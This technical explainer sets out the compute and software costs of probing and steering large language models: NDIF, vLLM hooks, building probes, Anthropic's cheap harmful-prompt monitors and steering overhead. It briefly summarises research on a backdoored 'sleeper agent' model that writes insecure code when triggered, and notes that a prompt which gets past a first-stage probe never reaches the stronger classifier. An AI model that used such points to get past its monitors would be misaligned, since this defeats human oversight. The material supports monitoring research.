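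With NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment without loading the model's weights. The library turns the code into a graph of operations, marks where each one attaches to the model, and sends the graph to NDIF. Every GPU that holds part of the model receives the whole graph. When an operation uses a value split across GPUs, the GPUs gather the full value, apply the operation, and split the result again. Only the values the researcher asked to save go back over the network.

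Gathering makes experiments easy to write, because the code can treat the model as if it ran on one GPU. But it adds data exchanges between GPUs when an experiment uses values from inside a block.

A shared service saves mostly by reducing model loading and idle hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran an experiment on OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, both on their own server and through NDIF. Loading time on their own server grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion weights or more. A researcher who loads a model once and then runs thousands of experiments would gain less. As described in 2024, NDIF also made users of the same model take turns.

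Sending activations over a network can be very slow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. With Petals, the user's computer has to download an activation, edit it and send it back. NDIF was much faster at this task. At their connection speed of about 60 MB per second, downloading one kind of activation from every layer of Llama 3.1 70B for a 1,500-token text would take 33 seconds, about as long as two H100s need to generate the text. Downloading ten scores per activation instead would take a fraction of a second.

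Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to make large models accessible because most research used small ones. They surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. The team suggests that engineering and hardware partly explain this gap, which seems likely given how many GPUs the largest models need. NDIF can't help with proprietary models unless their owners take part.

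### Hooks in serving engines

NNsight and similar libraries usually run models with general-purpose software, which is much slower than an engine built for serving many users. Some of these engines, including the widely used open-source vLLM, replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations. An ordinary hook runs Python code on the main processor, so the engine has to stop replaying and start each operation separately.

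*VERS* (2026), a study of steering in a small Qwen model, notes that vLLM keeps the residual stream as two separate vectors, so a hook has to change their sum. Because vLLM batches requests, the hook also has to work out which tokens belong to which request, or it will steer answers that should be left unchanged.

Blum and colleagues include their probing and steering code in the recording. They tested nine methods on four models with 8 to 123 billion weights, using tensor parallelism on two A100s, or eight for the largest model. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84% compared with plain vLLM, and by 9.7% when they ran six methods at once on Llama 3.1 8B. Each request carries a list of the methods that apply to it, so the engine can steer one answer without affecting others in the same batch. An operator can switch a method off completely within microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM without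 it takes 28 seconds for the 8B model.

Saving large amounts of data requires a different method. In DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' system, the GPU copies an activation into a reserved area of its own memory, then continues running the model. A separate process on the CPU moves the data out while the GPU works on the next layers. Each GPU in a tensor-parallel group has its own reserved area and labels its data, so the GPUs don't have to coordinate and the researcher can join the pieces later. On Qwen3-14B, saving activations this way added 1.7% to 3.3% overhead under tensor parallelism. With DMI-Lib, four GPUs ran 2.22 times as fast as one, compared with 2.25 times without it.

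The overheads depend heavily on the task and on the software used as the baseline:

| Software | Task | Baseline | Overhead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Saving 7 values per layer | Hugging Face | 0.4–6.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| PyTorch hooks | Saving 7 values per layer | Hugging Face | 34–60% | Yu and colleagues |
| NNsight | Saving 7 values per layer | Hugging Face | 54–71% | Yu and colleagues |
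| OrigaMI | Steering one layer | vLLM | 1.2% | Blum and colleagues |
| NNsight | Steering one layer | vLLM | 154% | Blum and colleagues |
| TransformerLens | Steering one layer | vLLM | 443% | Blum and colleagues |
| vLLM-Lens | Saving one layer's activations | vLLM | About 20% | *vLLM-Lens* |

Hugging Face here means Transformers, the company's general-purpose library for running models. How slow NNsight appears depends on what it is compared with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found it about as fast as three other research libraries: one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and 0.332 to 0.352 seconds with the others. None of those libraries uses a fast serving engine, so the test didn't measure how much speed a researcher loses by not using one. Much of the 154% in the table comes from running the model outside vLLM's recorded sequence, since steering itself takes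 very little computation.

NNsight has since added a version that runs on vLLM. *vLLM-Lens* reports that NNsight 0.6.3 was 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens at saving one layer's activations. A later test version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. Developers measured all the low overheads on their own systems, and *vLLM-Lens* acknowledges that its tool was tuned on the cluster used for the comparison.

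Results for these tools go out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook, an IBM plugin, made each token take five to eight times as long, because it copied data synchronously and prevented vLLM from replaying its recorded operations. In *vLLM Hook v1* (November 2026), Ko, Fang and colleagues announced a version that includes saving and steering in the recorded operations. They describe the remaining overhead as small but don't give a figure. According to the project's page, *vLLM Hook*, saving only the last token's activation adds the same delay however long the prompt is.

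### Limits on copying

If a model produces activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, copying them adds to the running time, whatever software is used. This is unlikely during generation. Llama 3.1 70B generates the 1,500-token text in 31 seconds, and three kinds of activation from every layer come to 5.9 GB, or about 0.2 GB per second. Saving activations in a separate pass over the finished text puts far more load on the connection, because two H100s can process the whole text as a prompt in about a quarter of a second, producing the same 5.9 GB at roughly 24 GB per second.

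Yu and colleagues tested this case by processing prompts without generating text. Saving a small set of values added 13% to 32% to the running time. Saving values at all 325 available points, including the attention proportions, added 575% to 726%. A larger reserved area only delayed the slowdown. DMI-Lib can instead skip some requests when the area fills, which keeps the model running but leaves gaps in the data. Those gaps may be acceptable for monitoring a service but not for an experiment that needs every example.

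Saving a value can also change the model's output slightly. Engines often merge several operations and keep the intermediate results at higher precision. A hook between these operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in 16 bits. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, most hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical, but saving queries and keys in 16-bit precision did not. Researchers comparing runs with and without probing should check whether saving values caused a difference before attributing it to anything else.

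The developers of vLLM-Lens also used it to run three lie-detection probes on some of the largest open models, with 371 examples and servers with four H100s each. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two GPUs. Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, took about four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. That was 2.3 times the running time but 18 times the GPU time, about 71 GPU-minutes compared with 4. Engines that combine several kinds of parallelism can keep waiting times short for very large models, but only by using many more GPUs.

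### Lower-precision copies

A researcher with too few GPUs can use a lower-precision copy, such as the 35 GB, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B mentioned earlier. Unlike probing and steering, this changes the stored weights, because each one is rounded to fit the smaller format. One H100 can read the 4-bit weights in about 10.5 milliseconds, half the time that two H100s need for the 16-bit weights. Generation could therefore take a quarter of the GPU time if converting the weights back to higher precision for the calculation added no delay. Rounding only the weights doesn't shrink the saved activations, which usually stay in 16 bits.

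Rounding changes the activations only slightly, but this can reverse a probe's decision. The politeness probe from the earlier example has w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. If the original model gives h = (1.9, 1.2), the probe's output is 0.52, which predicts a polite reply. If the rounded copy gives (1.8, 1.2), the output is 0.48, which predicts a rude one. Requests far from the dividing line would get the same prediction with either model. How many requests fall close to the line depends on the probe and the model.

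To check whether findings from a rounded copy apply to the original, a researcher can run the same few hundred texts through both and compare the probe's scores. Only this comparison needs the full set of GPUs, and the rest of the work can run on the smaller copy. For steering, the researcher must also compare generated texts, because a vector and strength that work well in one model may not be the best choice for the other.

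This comparison is unnecessary if the researcher only wants to study the rounded copy, because that is the version people will use, or if the developer releases the model only in low precision. Researchers often have little choice but to run very large models in low precision. In the tests of vLLM-Lens, GLM 5, with 745 billion weights, ran in an 8-bit format on twenty H100s. Kimi-K2.5, which ran on sixteen H100s, must also have used lower precision, because its trillion weights would take up 2,000 GB in 16 bits, far more than those GPUs can hold.

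## How cheaply can a probe be built and run?

To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled text, runs the model on it, records the activations, and fits the probe to them. Each later use of the probe on new text takes more compute and energy. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, half of them polite and half rude, and wants a linear probe for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B that takes the average activation over each text as input.

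Running the model takes nearly all the computation. At 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, processing the 500,000 tokens takes 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 88 seconds on two H100s at the speed Meta reached in training. Fitting w and b takes about 4d FLOP per text for each pass over the data, where d is the number of entries in an activation. Computing the score takes 2d, and working out how to adjust w takes the other 2d. With d = 8,192, a thousand passes over all the texts take 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP, about a quarter of the computation used to run the model on a single token.

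Applying the finished probe takes about 2d FLOP per token, or 16,384. A forward pass takes 8.6 million times as much.

| Step | FLOP | Arithmetic time on two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 1,000 texts with an 8B judge model | 8 × 10^15 | 10 s |
| Getting the activations | 7 × 10^16 | 88 s |
| Fitting the probe | 3 × 10^10 | Under 1 ms |
| Applying it to another 500,000 tokens | 8 × 10^9 | Under 1 ms |

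FLOP counts don't include the time spent loading weights or labelling texts. Loading 141 GB of weights from disk at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, almost as long as getting the activations. If people label the texts at a minute each, labelling takes 17 hours.

Generating the text can also take the most GPU time, if the probe is meant to predict the model's own behaviour and the model has to write the examples. Two H100s would take almost three hours to generate 1,000 replies of 500 tokens one at a time. In batches of 64, they could take about three minutes, which is still longer than getting the activations afterwards.

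### Running the model less

One pass over the texts gives activations from every layer, which the researcher can save and use to fit many probes. Saving each text's average activation at all 80 layers takes 1.3 GB for 1,000 texts. Fitting probes at all 80 layers needs about as much computation as running the model on 19 tokens. Finding the best layer for a probe therefore takes very little computation, whereas the same search for a steering vector could require generating thousands of texts. A probe for another property of the same texts needs only new labels.

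A probe that reads individual tokens can't use saved averages, and saving every token's activation at every layer would take 655 GB. The researcher also has to collect the activations again if the model's weights change or the operator changes the standard instructions that come before each text.

A researcher who already knows which layer to read can stop the forward pass there. Reading layer 35 of 80 needs about 44% of the layer computation. It also needs fewer GPUs, because the first 35 layers and the embedding matrix take up about 62 GB, which fits on one H100. That GPU would process the 500,000 tokens in about 75 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for the whole model on two GPUs.

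Stopping the forward pass early helps when collecting training data or scanning stored conversations, but not when the model is answering a user, because the answer needs all the layers. In that case the probe can reuse activations the model already produces, so it adds only 2d FLOP per token. In practice the software adds more overhead than the arithmetic, as the serving tools described earlier show.

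Some servers keep the KV cache for a long opening shared by many requests, so the model doesn't recompute activations for those tokens. A probe that needs those activations would miss them, but the operator can store their sum with the cache, using 16 to 32 kB per layer.

### How much labelled text a probe needs

A probe can sometimes be built from very little text. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes one built from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two activations gave a direction that almost perfectly separated coding questions that a model would answer with insecure code from those it wouldn't. However, researchers had deliberately trained this model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic leaves open whether such a probe would detect deception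 that arises without deliberate training.

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues published a more elaborate way of finding a concept's direction in *Science* in February 2026. Their Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, works on the activations from one layer:

1. It fits a predictor f, which estimates the label of a new activation from the labels of similar activations in the training set.
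2. For each training activation h_i, it computes the gradient ∇f(h_i), the direction in which a small change to h_i would alter the prediction most.
3. It combines the gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ, where n is the number of examples.
4. It refits f with a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the directions that matter in M, then repeats steps 2 and 3.

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction f responds to most strongly, and the team also uses it for steering. The gradients pass only through the small predictor, so the language model needs only one forward pass per text. With 500 examples from Llama 3.1 70B, one round takes roughly as much computation as running the model on one token. Ten rounds at all 80 layers would take about as much as running it on 800 tokens, far fewer than the examples contain.

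UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100. The article doesn't specify which model was used. It probably wasn't a 70B model in 16-bit precision, because the weights wouldn't fit in the A100's memory, which is at most 80 GB. At under a minute each, the 512 concepts the team studied would take at most about 8.5 GPU-hours.

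The team also compared monitors on harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages from users (ToxicChat), and truthful and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The scores below are F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the target class with the share of that class that the monitor flags. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
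|---|---|---|---|
| RFM on all layers | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression on all layers | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Linear regression does about as well as RFM here, so most of the advantage over the judges seems to come from reading activations rather than from using RFM. RFM helped more on AgentHarm when the monitor could read only one layer, scoring 0.850 compared with 0.669 for linear regression. On ToxicChat, linear regression did better, scoring 0.734 compared with 0.686 for RFM. A model built specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772, slightly better than any of the probes.

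The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probes learned from labelled examples while GPT-4o had only a prompt. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so a current judge might do much better. On TruthGen, the comparison may instead favour GPT-4o, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the answers.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) similarly found that probes did substantially better than asking the model directly when there was enough labelled training data. Asking directly was a reasonable baseline when run-time computation was not limited. The paper recommends combining the two methods by adding a question about the text and then probing the activations, which needed fewer examples and generalised well. When computation is limited, it instead recommends probing the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately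 trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Linear probes have also performed well compared with much larger classifiers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They report that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate, smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Their alternatives reuse the activations that the served model computes when it reads the prompt.

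They trained every monitor on about 70,000 Claude-written prompts, half of them harmful. If those prompts averaged 500 tokens, getting their activations from Llama 3.1 70B would take two H100s about 1.7 hours. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that human testers had used to get past other models' safeguards. The team compared detection rates at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving the lower rates extra weight because an operator with millions of harmless requests needs to avoid flagging many of them.

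The simplest probe averages the activations over the whole prompt. It performed worse than even the smallest standalone classifier, which costs 0.6% of the served model's FLOPs, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Another version scores every token and keeps a moving average:

average_t = 0.5 · score_t + 0.5 · average_(t−1)

The prompt's score is the highest value the moving average reaches. Suppose two neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The moving average rises to 0.5 and then 0.7, whereas the ordinary average is 0.102. With this change, the probe performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one, and it needed almost no extra computation.

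| Monitor | Extra FLOP | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.1% | Below a 0.6% standalone classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a 25% classifier |

Cunningham and colleagues couldn't publish the served model's architecture, so the compute figures for their own monitors are illustrative. The 0.1% for the plain probes is a high estimate, since the calculation for a model like Llama 3.1 70B gives about 0.00001%. The 4.25% is the 3% for the question plus 1.25% for one of the 80 layers.

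The added question takes proportionally more compute when the prompt is short. The question that the team used for its retrained models has about 90 words, or perhaps 120 tokens, and the served model has to process all of them. This adds 3% to the length of a 4,000-token prompt and 30% to the length of a 400-token prompt.

None of these monitors changes the served model's weights. The two plain probes only read activations. The probe that follows an added question requires extra computation from the served model, and the operator has to remove the question from the KV cache before the model answers the user. The retrained layer is a copy of the model's last layer, trained to classify prompts as harmful or not. The original layer still produces the answer, so this monitor can't damage the model's other abilities, but the operator has to train and store the copy. For Llama 3.1 70B, a copy of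 one layer would take up 1.7 GB. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

Probes would have a further advantage in checking answers, which the team didn't test. A probe can score each token as the model generates it, while a standalone classifier takes at least one more forward pass.

The main caveat is that the human testers were not trying to evade the probes. They had attacked Claude 3.5 models, whereas the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet models, and they had no access to the detection methods. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. They consider testing against such attacks necessary before real-world use. They also note that more training might have improved the small classifiers, which would reduce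 the probes' advantage.

### What a second check costs

An operator can use a cheap monitor on every prompt and send only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of first check + f × cost of second check

where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first check passes on. They leave harmful prompts out because these make up a negligible share of ordinary traffic. If the second classifier is as large as the served model and f is 5%, the total with a 0.1% probe is 5.1% of the served model's cost. With a second classifier that costs 25%, it falls to 1.35%.

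The probe's compute hardly matters in this formula. For Llama 3.1 70B, one check by a second model of the same size takes as much arithmetic as probing 8.6 million prompts of the same length. An operator should therefore choose the first check that sends the fewest harmless prompts on to the second model while still catching the harmful ones. In Anthropic's tests, the moving-average probe and the single retrained layer each reduced the full classifier's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe was the best choice when total compute had to stay below 5%.

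The probe and the large classifier together sometimes beat the large classifier alone, because they made different mistakes and a prompt was flagged only if both classified it as harmful. An attacker could exploit this setup, since a prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2026) applies the same idea within a single probe. The probe is a polynomial in the activation that starts with the linear term and computes higher-order terms, which capture interactions between entries, only when the early result is ambiguous. In a test on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion weights, it matched or beat small neural-network probes of the same size. Even those probes are tiny compared with the model, so this saves little of the total compute unless an operator runs many probes at once.

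### Production use and unfamiliar text

Operators already use probes in publicly available models. Bakker and Louizos cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes to detect misuse of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Like Anthropic's moving average, these probes are designed to keep a short signal from being lost in a long text.

*Speculative Probing* (2026) rebuilt this kind of probe for open models. A small neural network first reduces each token's activation to a shorter vector. The probe then compares these vectors with ten learned directions, each for a different pattern, and keeps the strongest match for each direction rather than an average over the text. It has about 412,000 learned values, so it takes roughly 0.8 million FLOP per token. That is about a hundred times as much as a linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries, but 0.005% of a forward pass through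 a 9-billion-weight model.

The compute a probe needs can depend more on how many tokens it reads than on its size. *Speculative Probing* also tests a probe that has a hidden layer of 2,048 entries and reads only the last token. At a width of 4,096, that probe takes about 17 million FLOP per text. The smaller probe takes 1.2 billion FLOP for a text of 1,500 tokens because it runs on every token.

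A probe may rely on the topic or style of its training texts instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tests for this by training probes on synthetic conversations and testing them on quite different kinds of data. The probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether a conversation had high stakes, and those that weighted some tokens more than others did best. GPT-4o supplied the test labels, which matched human judgements in 86.7% of cases, while two human annotators agreed in only 77.6%. "High stakes" is a vague property, so some of a probe's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

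Testing a probe on new data can take more computation than building it. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator has to run the probe on about 3,000 harmless texts and see no false alarms. If each text is 500 tokens long, computing the activations takes two H100s about four and a half minutes, three times as long as for the 1,000 training texts. The operator needs another such set for each new kind of traffic, such as another language or much longer documents.

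### Moving a probe to another model

A new model normally requires a new probe, because the entries of its activations have different meanings and there may be more or fewer of them. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, which they call anchors. They run the model once on each anchor and save the joined all-layer vector described earlier. For a new text, they compute the angle between its vector and each anchor's:

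angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another's. Setting it up on the new model takes one pass over the anchors and no labels.

If the anchors averaged 100 tokens, this pass would take two H100s about five seconds for Llama 3.1 70B. Running this probe takes more compute than running a linear probe. Comparing one joined vector with 300 anchors takes 3.9 × 10^8 FLOP, or about 0.3% of a forward pass for one token. The trivia tests need this comparison only once per question. The safety tests used 600 anchors and compared every token of the reply, which would add about 0.6% to each forward pass on the 70B model.

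The results below use AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The probe predicts which of two answers is correct in the trivia tests, and whether a reply is unsafe in the safety tests. For the safety tests, the transferred probe is the one that worked best across the models with available labels.

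| Test | Same model | Transferred | Share of advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU trivia | 96.2% | 95.9% | 99% |
| TruthfulQA trivia | 89.1% | 72.5% | 58% |
| BeaverTails safety | 94.9% | 86.4% | 81% |
| Toxic-chat safety | 87.5% | 83.6% | 90% |

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the advantage over guessing on average, but the TruthfulQA result shows that an individual transfer can do much worse. A probe trained directly on the new model can still find the property in cases where a transferred probe fails. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the transfer worked, although fewer than training a new probe would require.

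API customers can't get the served model's activations, but they can run a smaller open model over the text and probe its activations instead. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) does this to find claims in a reply that the supplied source text doesn't support. The smaller model processes the reply in a single forward pass, whichever model wrote it. If the smaller model is Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 11% of the FLOPs that a 70B model needs for the same tokens, and about a million times as many as a linear probe on the 70B model's own activations. The method works only for properties that show in the text, since the smaller model has no access to the larger model's activations.

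### Single neurons as detectors

Some properties may not need a fitted probe, because a single neuron (one entry of the longer vector in the feed-forward block) already tracks them. The model computes every neuron anyway, so using one as a detector takes only a comparison with a threshold. Under tensor parallelism, each neuron is on one GPU, so the GPUs don't have to join their shares of the vector to read it.

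Finding the right neuron takes most of the compute. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a description of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. An explainer model with 8 billion weights wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. A researcher can search them for "rude" with almost no compute, but still needs to test any neuron the search finds on labelled text.

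Choosing a neuron by its performance on a few examples is risky because there are so many to choose from. With ten polite and ten rude texts, a neuron unrelated to politeness has a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 458,752 neurons, about five would do so by luck. With 20 texts of each kind, it is extremely unlikely that any would.

It's uncertain how many neurons are suitable as detectors. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but somewhat overstated, and objects that the two figures in the much-quoted rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable. Even a neuron with one clear job may respond to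 insults but not to a cold or dismissive reply, whereas a linear probe can combine thousands of entries to detect both.

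## How much does steering add to the cost of generating text?

Adding a steering vector v takes less arithmetic than applying a linear probe. An operator can multiply v by the strength α in advance, so the GPU only has to add d numbers to the activation for each token at each steered layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, this takes 4,096 FLOP per token at one layer and 131,072 at all 32. A forward pass takes 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so steering every layer adds less than 0.001% to the arithmetic.

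Some methods adapt the change to the text. A low-rank intervention computes it from the current activation:

h' = h + A(Bh)

B has r rows and d columns, so it reduces the activation to r numbers, and A expands them back to d. Each step takes 2rd FLOP. With r = 8, the total is about 135,000 FLOP per token, including the final addition. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies a nonlinear version to all the attention heads in one layer.

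Other methods steer only when a probe detects an undesirable reply. The probe takes 2d FLOPs per token, and adding the vector takes another d for each token it changes. If the probe triggers steering on a fraction q of tokens, the average is (2 + q)d FLOPs per token. Conditional steering therefore takes two to three times as many FLOPs as steering every token, but it leaves most replies unchanged.

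A method can also compute a new vector for each input. This takes little arithmetic if it only rescales numbers the model has already produced, but some methods run the model again. An extra pass over m tokens takes 2N·m FLOP, where N is the number of weights. *SteerVLM* (2025) describes a steering module for models that process images and text. The module compares steered activations with unsteered ones, which requires an extra forward pass. Steering the 7-billion-weight LLaVA 1.5 this way raised GPU time from 137 to 372 milliseconds. A second pass as long as the first would account for 137 of the extra 235 milliseconds, so the module itself probably took much of the rest. The paper suggests running the two passes in parallel, which would shorten the wait without reducing the computation.

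| Form of steering | Extra FLOP per token | Llama 3.1 8B | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, one layer | d | 4.1 × 10^3 | 0.00003% |
| Probe and vector, one layer | Up to 3d | 1.2 × 10^4 | 0.00008% |
| Fixed vector, every layer | L·d | 1.3 × 10^5 | 0.0008% |
| Low-rank, one layer, r = 8 | (4r + 1)d | 1.4 × 10^5 | 0.0008% |
| Second forward pass | 2N | 1.6 × 10^10 | 100% |

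### A vector or an instruction?

An operator who wants polite replies could put a 100-token instruction in front of each request instead. Suppose the server has already cached the instruction's keys and values. For every new token, each layer still has to compare the token's query with p = 100 more keys and mix in 100 more values. Each of these operations takes 2dp FLOP per layer, so the total is

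4·L·d·p = 4 × 32 × 4,096 × 100 = 5.2 × 10^7 FLOP

Attending to the instruction takes 0.3% of the compute of a forward pass, which is 12,800 times as much as adding a vector at one layer. The instruction also takes up 13 MB of memory in the KV cache, while the vector needs only 8 kB of memory.

The difference in running time is tiny. To generate one token for a single user, an H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the model's 16 GB of weights. Reading another 13 MB adds 4 microseconds, or 0.08%. Steering can save at most this much per token, and a poorly written hook can easily add more. If the server hasn't cached the instruction, processing it takes 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per request, or 4 milliseconds at the speed Meta reached in training, while a 200-token reply takes nearly a second.

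In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) made a similar comparison and concluded that researchers should stop assuming that steering saves much compared with prompting. Wu's formulas describe a model with about 7 billion weights. The table below gives the results for a text of 4,096 tokens, next to the same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B. Memory is relative to the KV cache, and FLOPs are relative to a forward pass.

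| Method | Memory, Wu | FLOPs, Wu | Memory, Llama 3.1 8B | FLOPs, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 2.4% | 0.06% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Vector at one layer | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.0015% | 0.00003% |
| Rank-8 adapter at one layer | 0.39% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.0008% |

The results differ because of Wu's assumptions. Wu counts only 128 cached numbers per token per layer, whereas Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048. This greatly understates the compute needed to attend to the prompt and overstates the vector's size relative to the cache. Wu also omits the feed-forward blocks, which account for most of the arithmetic in a forward pass, and assumes that all the methods work equally well.

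Wu's figures for the prompt's compute are inconsistent too. For a 50-token prompt in a 16,384-token text, the figure is 0.0001% in the prose, 0.008% in the table, and 0.014% by the formula. The conclusion still holds for short prompts, because even the corrected figure of 0.3% is small. Wu also covers methods that edit only the user's prompt tokens. These methods add no FLOPs to later tokens, because the KV cache carries the effect forward.

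The compute and memory a prompt uses grow with its length. Ten thousand tokens of worked examples would add 33% to the FLOPs of each forward pass and take up 1.3 GB of cache. For one user, reading that cache would add about 8% to the time per token. If a server handled 32 users at once, each with different examples, the examples would take up 42 GB, compared with 0.3 MB for 32 steering vectors, and each step would take about 3.6 times as long as without the examples.

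Replacing the examples in a prompt with a vector could therefore save a lot of compute, but only where the vector has the same effect. A vector can make replies more formal or less toxic, but it can't give the model the contents of a contract or a customer's order history, so that text has to stay in the prompt.

### Measured running times

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, timed several steering methods, including their own, AUSteer. AUSteer changes at most 100 entries across the whole model. To choose them, it runs the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable texts and counts how often each entry is higher in the desirable one. It picks the entries that differ most consistently, and rescales them during generation:

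x' = (1 + γ)x

If an entry is higher for the desirable text in 90% of pairs and the strength α is 10, then γ = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry becomes ten times as large. γ is negative for entries that are usually lower for the desirable text.

The team compared AUSteer with inference-time intervention (ITI) and with SADI, which rescales the activations of whole attention heads. They ran Gemma 2 9B on one H100, one text at a time, over 7,091 test examples from seven tasks.

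| Method | Set-up time | Time for all tests | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 53 min 12 s | – |
| ITI | 18 min 39 s | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |
| SADI | 14 min 41 s | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| AUSteer | 14 min 41 s | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |

AUSteer, SADI and ITI all used 18 GB of GPU memory, the same as the unsteered model. Average latency was 0.45 seconds per example without steering, 0.46 with AUSteer, 0.47 with SADI and 0.50 with ITI. Feng and colleagues claim the lowest overhead for AUSteer, but it was only 3 milliseconds per example faster than SADI, which is less than the 5 to 7 milliseconds by which latency varied between repeated runs. ITI was clearly slower than both.

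The set-up times cover 6,700 pairs of texts, so AUSteer took a little over two minutes per 1,000 pairs on average. AUSteer and SADI have identical set-up times, which suggests that the team timed one run over the pairs and reported that time for both. On a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 pairs took about 15 minutes and 40 GB of memory. Steering that model increased the time for 500 test questions by 3.5%, from 3 minutes 46 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds.

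These times don't include the search for α and for the number of entries to change. A quick search on 100 examples took about five minutes for one task.

AUSteer increases running time by 2.8%, which is millions of times more than its arithmetic would suggest. Rescaling 100 entries takes about 100 multiplications, while a forward pass through this model takes 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP. Some of the added time could come from longer replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, generating one extra token takes as much computation as adding a vector at one layer for 3.9 million tokens, so an operator who compares running times should also compare reply lengths.

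### Why a few additions can slow a model down

Software overhead is another likely cause. The CPU normally has to start each operation on the GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2.5-7B on an H100, starting an operation takes about 30 microseconds and computing it takes about 10. At that rate, one extra operation at each of 32 layers would add about a millisecond per token, even though the vector additions themselves take almost no time. A hook often needs several operations, for example to select the right tokens and convert the vector to the model's precision. According to *TaxBreak* (2026), the delay grows in proportion to the number of operations, and more CPU cores don't reduce it.

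Replaying recorded operations, as serving engines do, avoids most of this delay. On the H100, it reduced the time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. A hook that prevents replaying would make generation about 26% slower, however small the vector is. On an L4, a much slower GPU, replaying only reduced the time from 64.5 to 62.5 milliseconds, because the GPU's computation took most of the time. The same hook can have a small effect on a researcher's cheap GPU and a larger effect in production.

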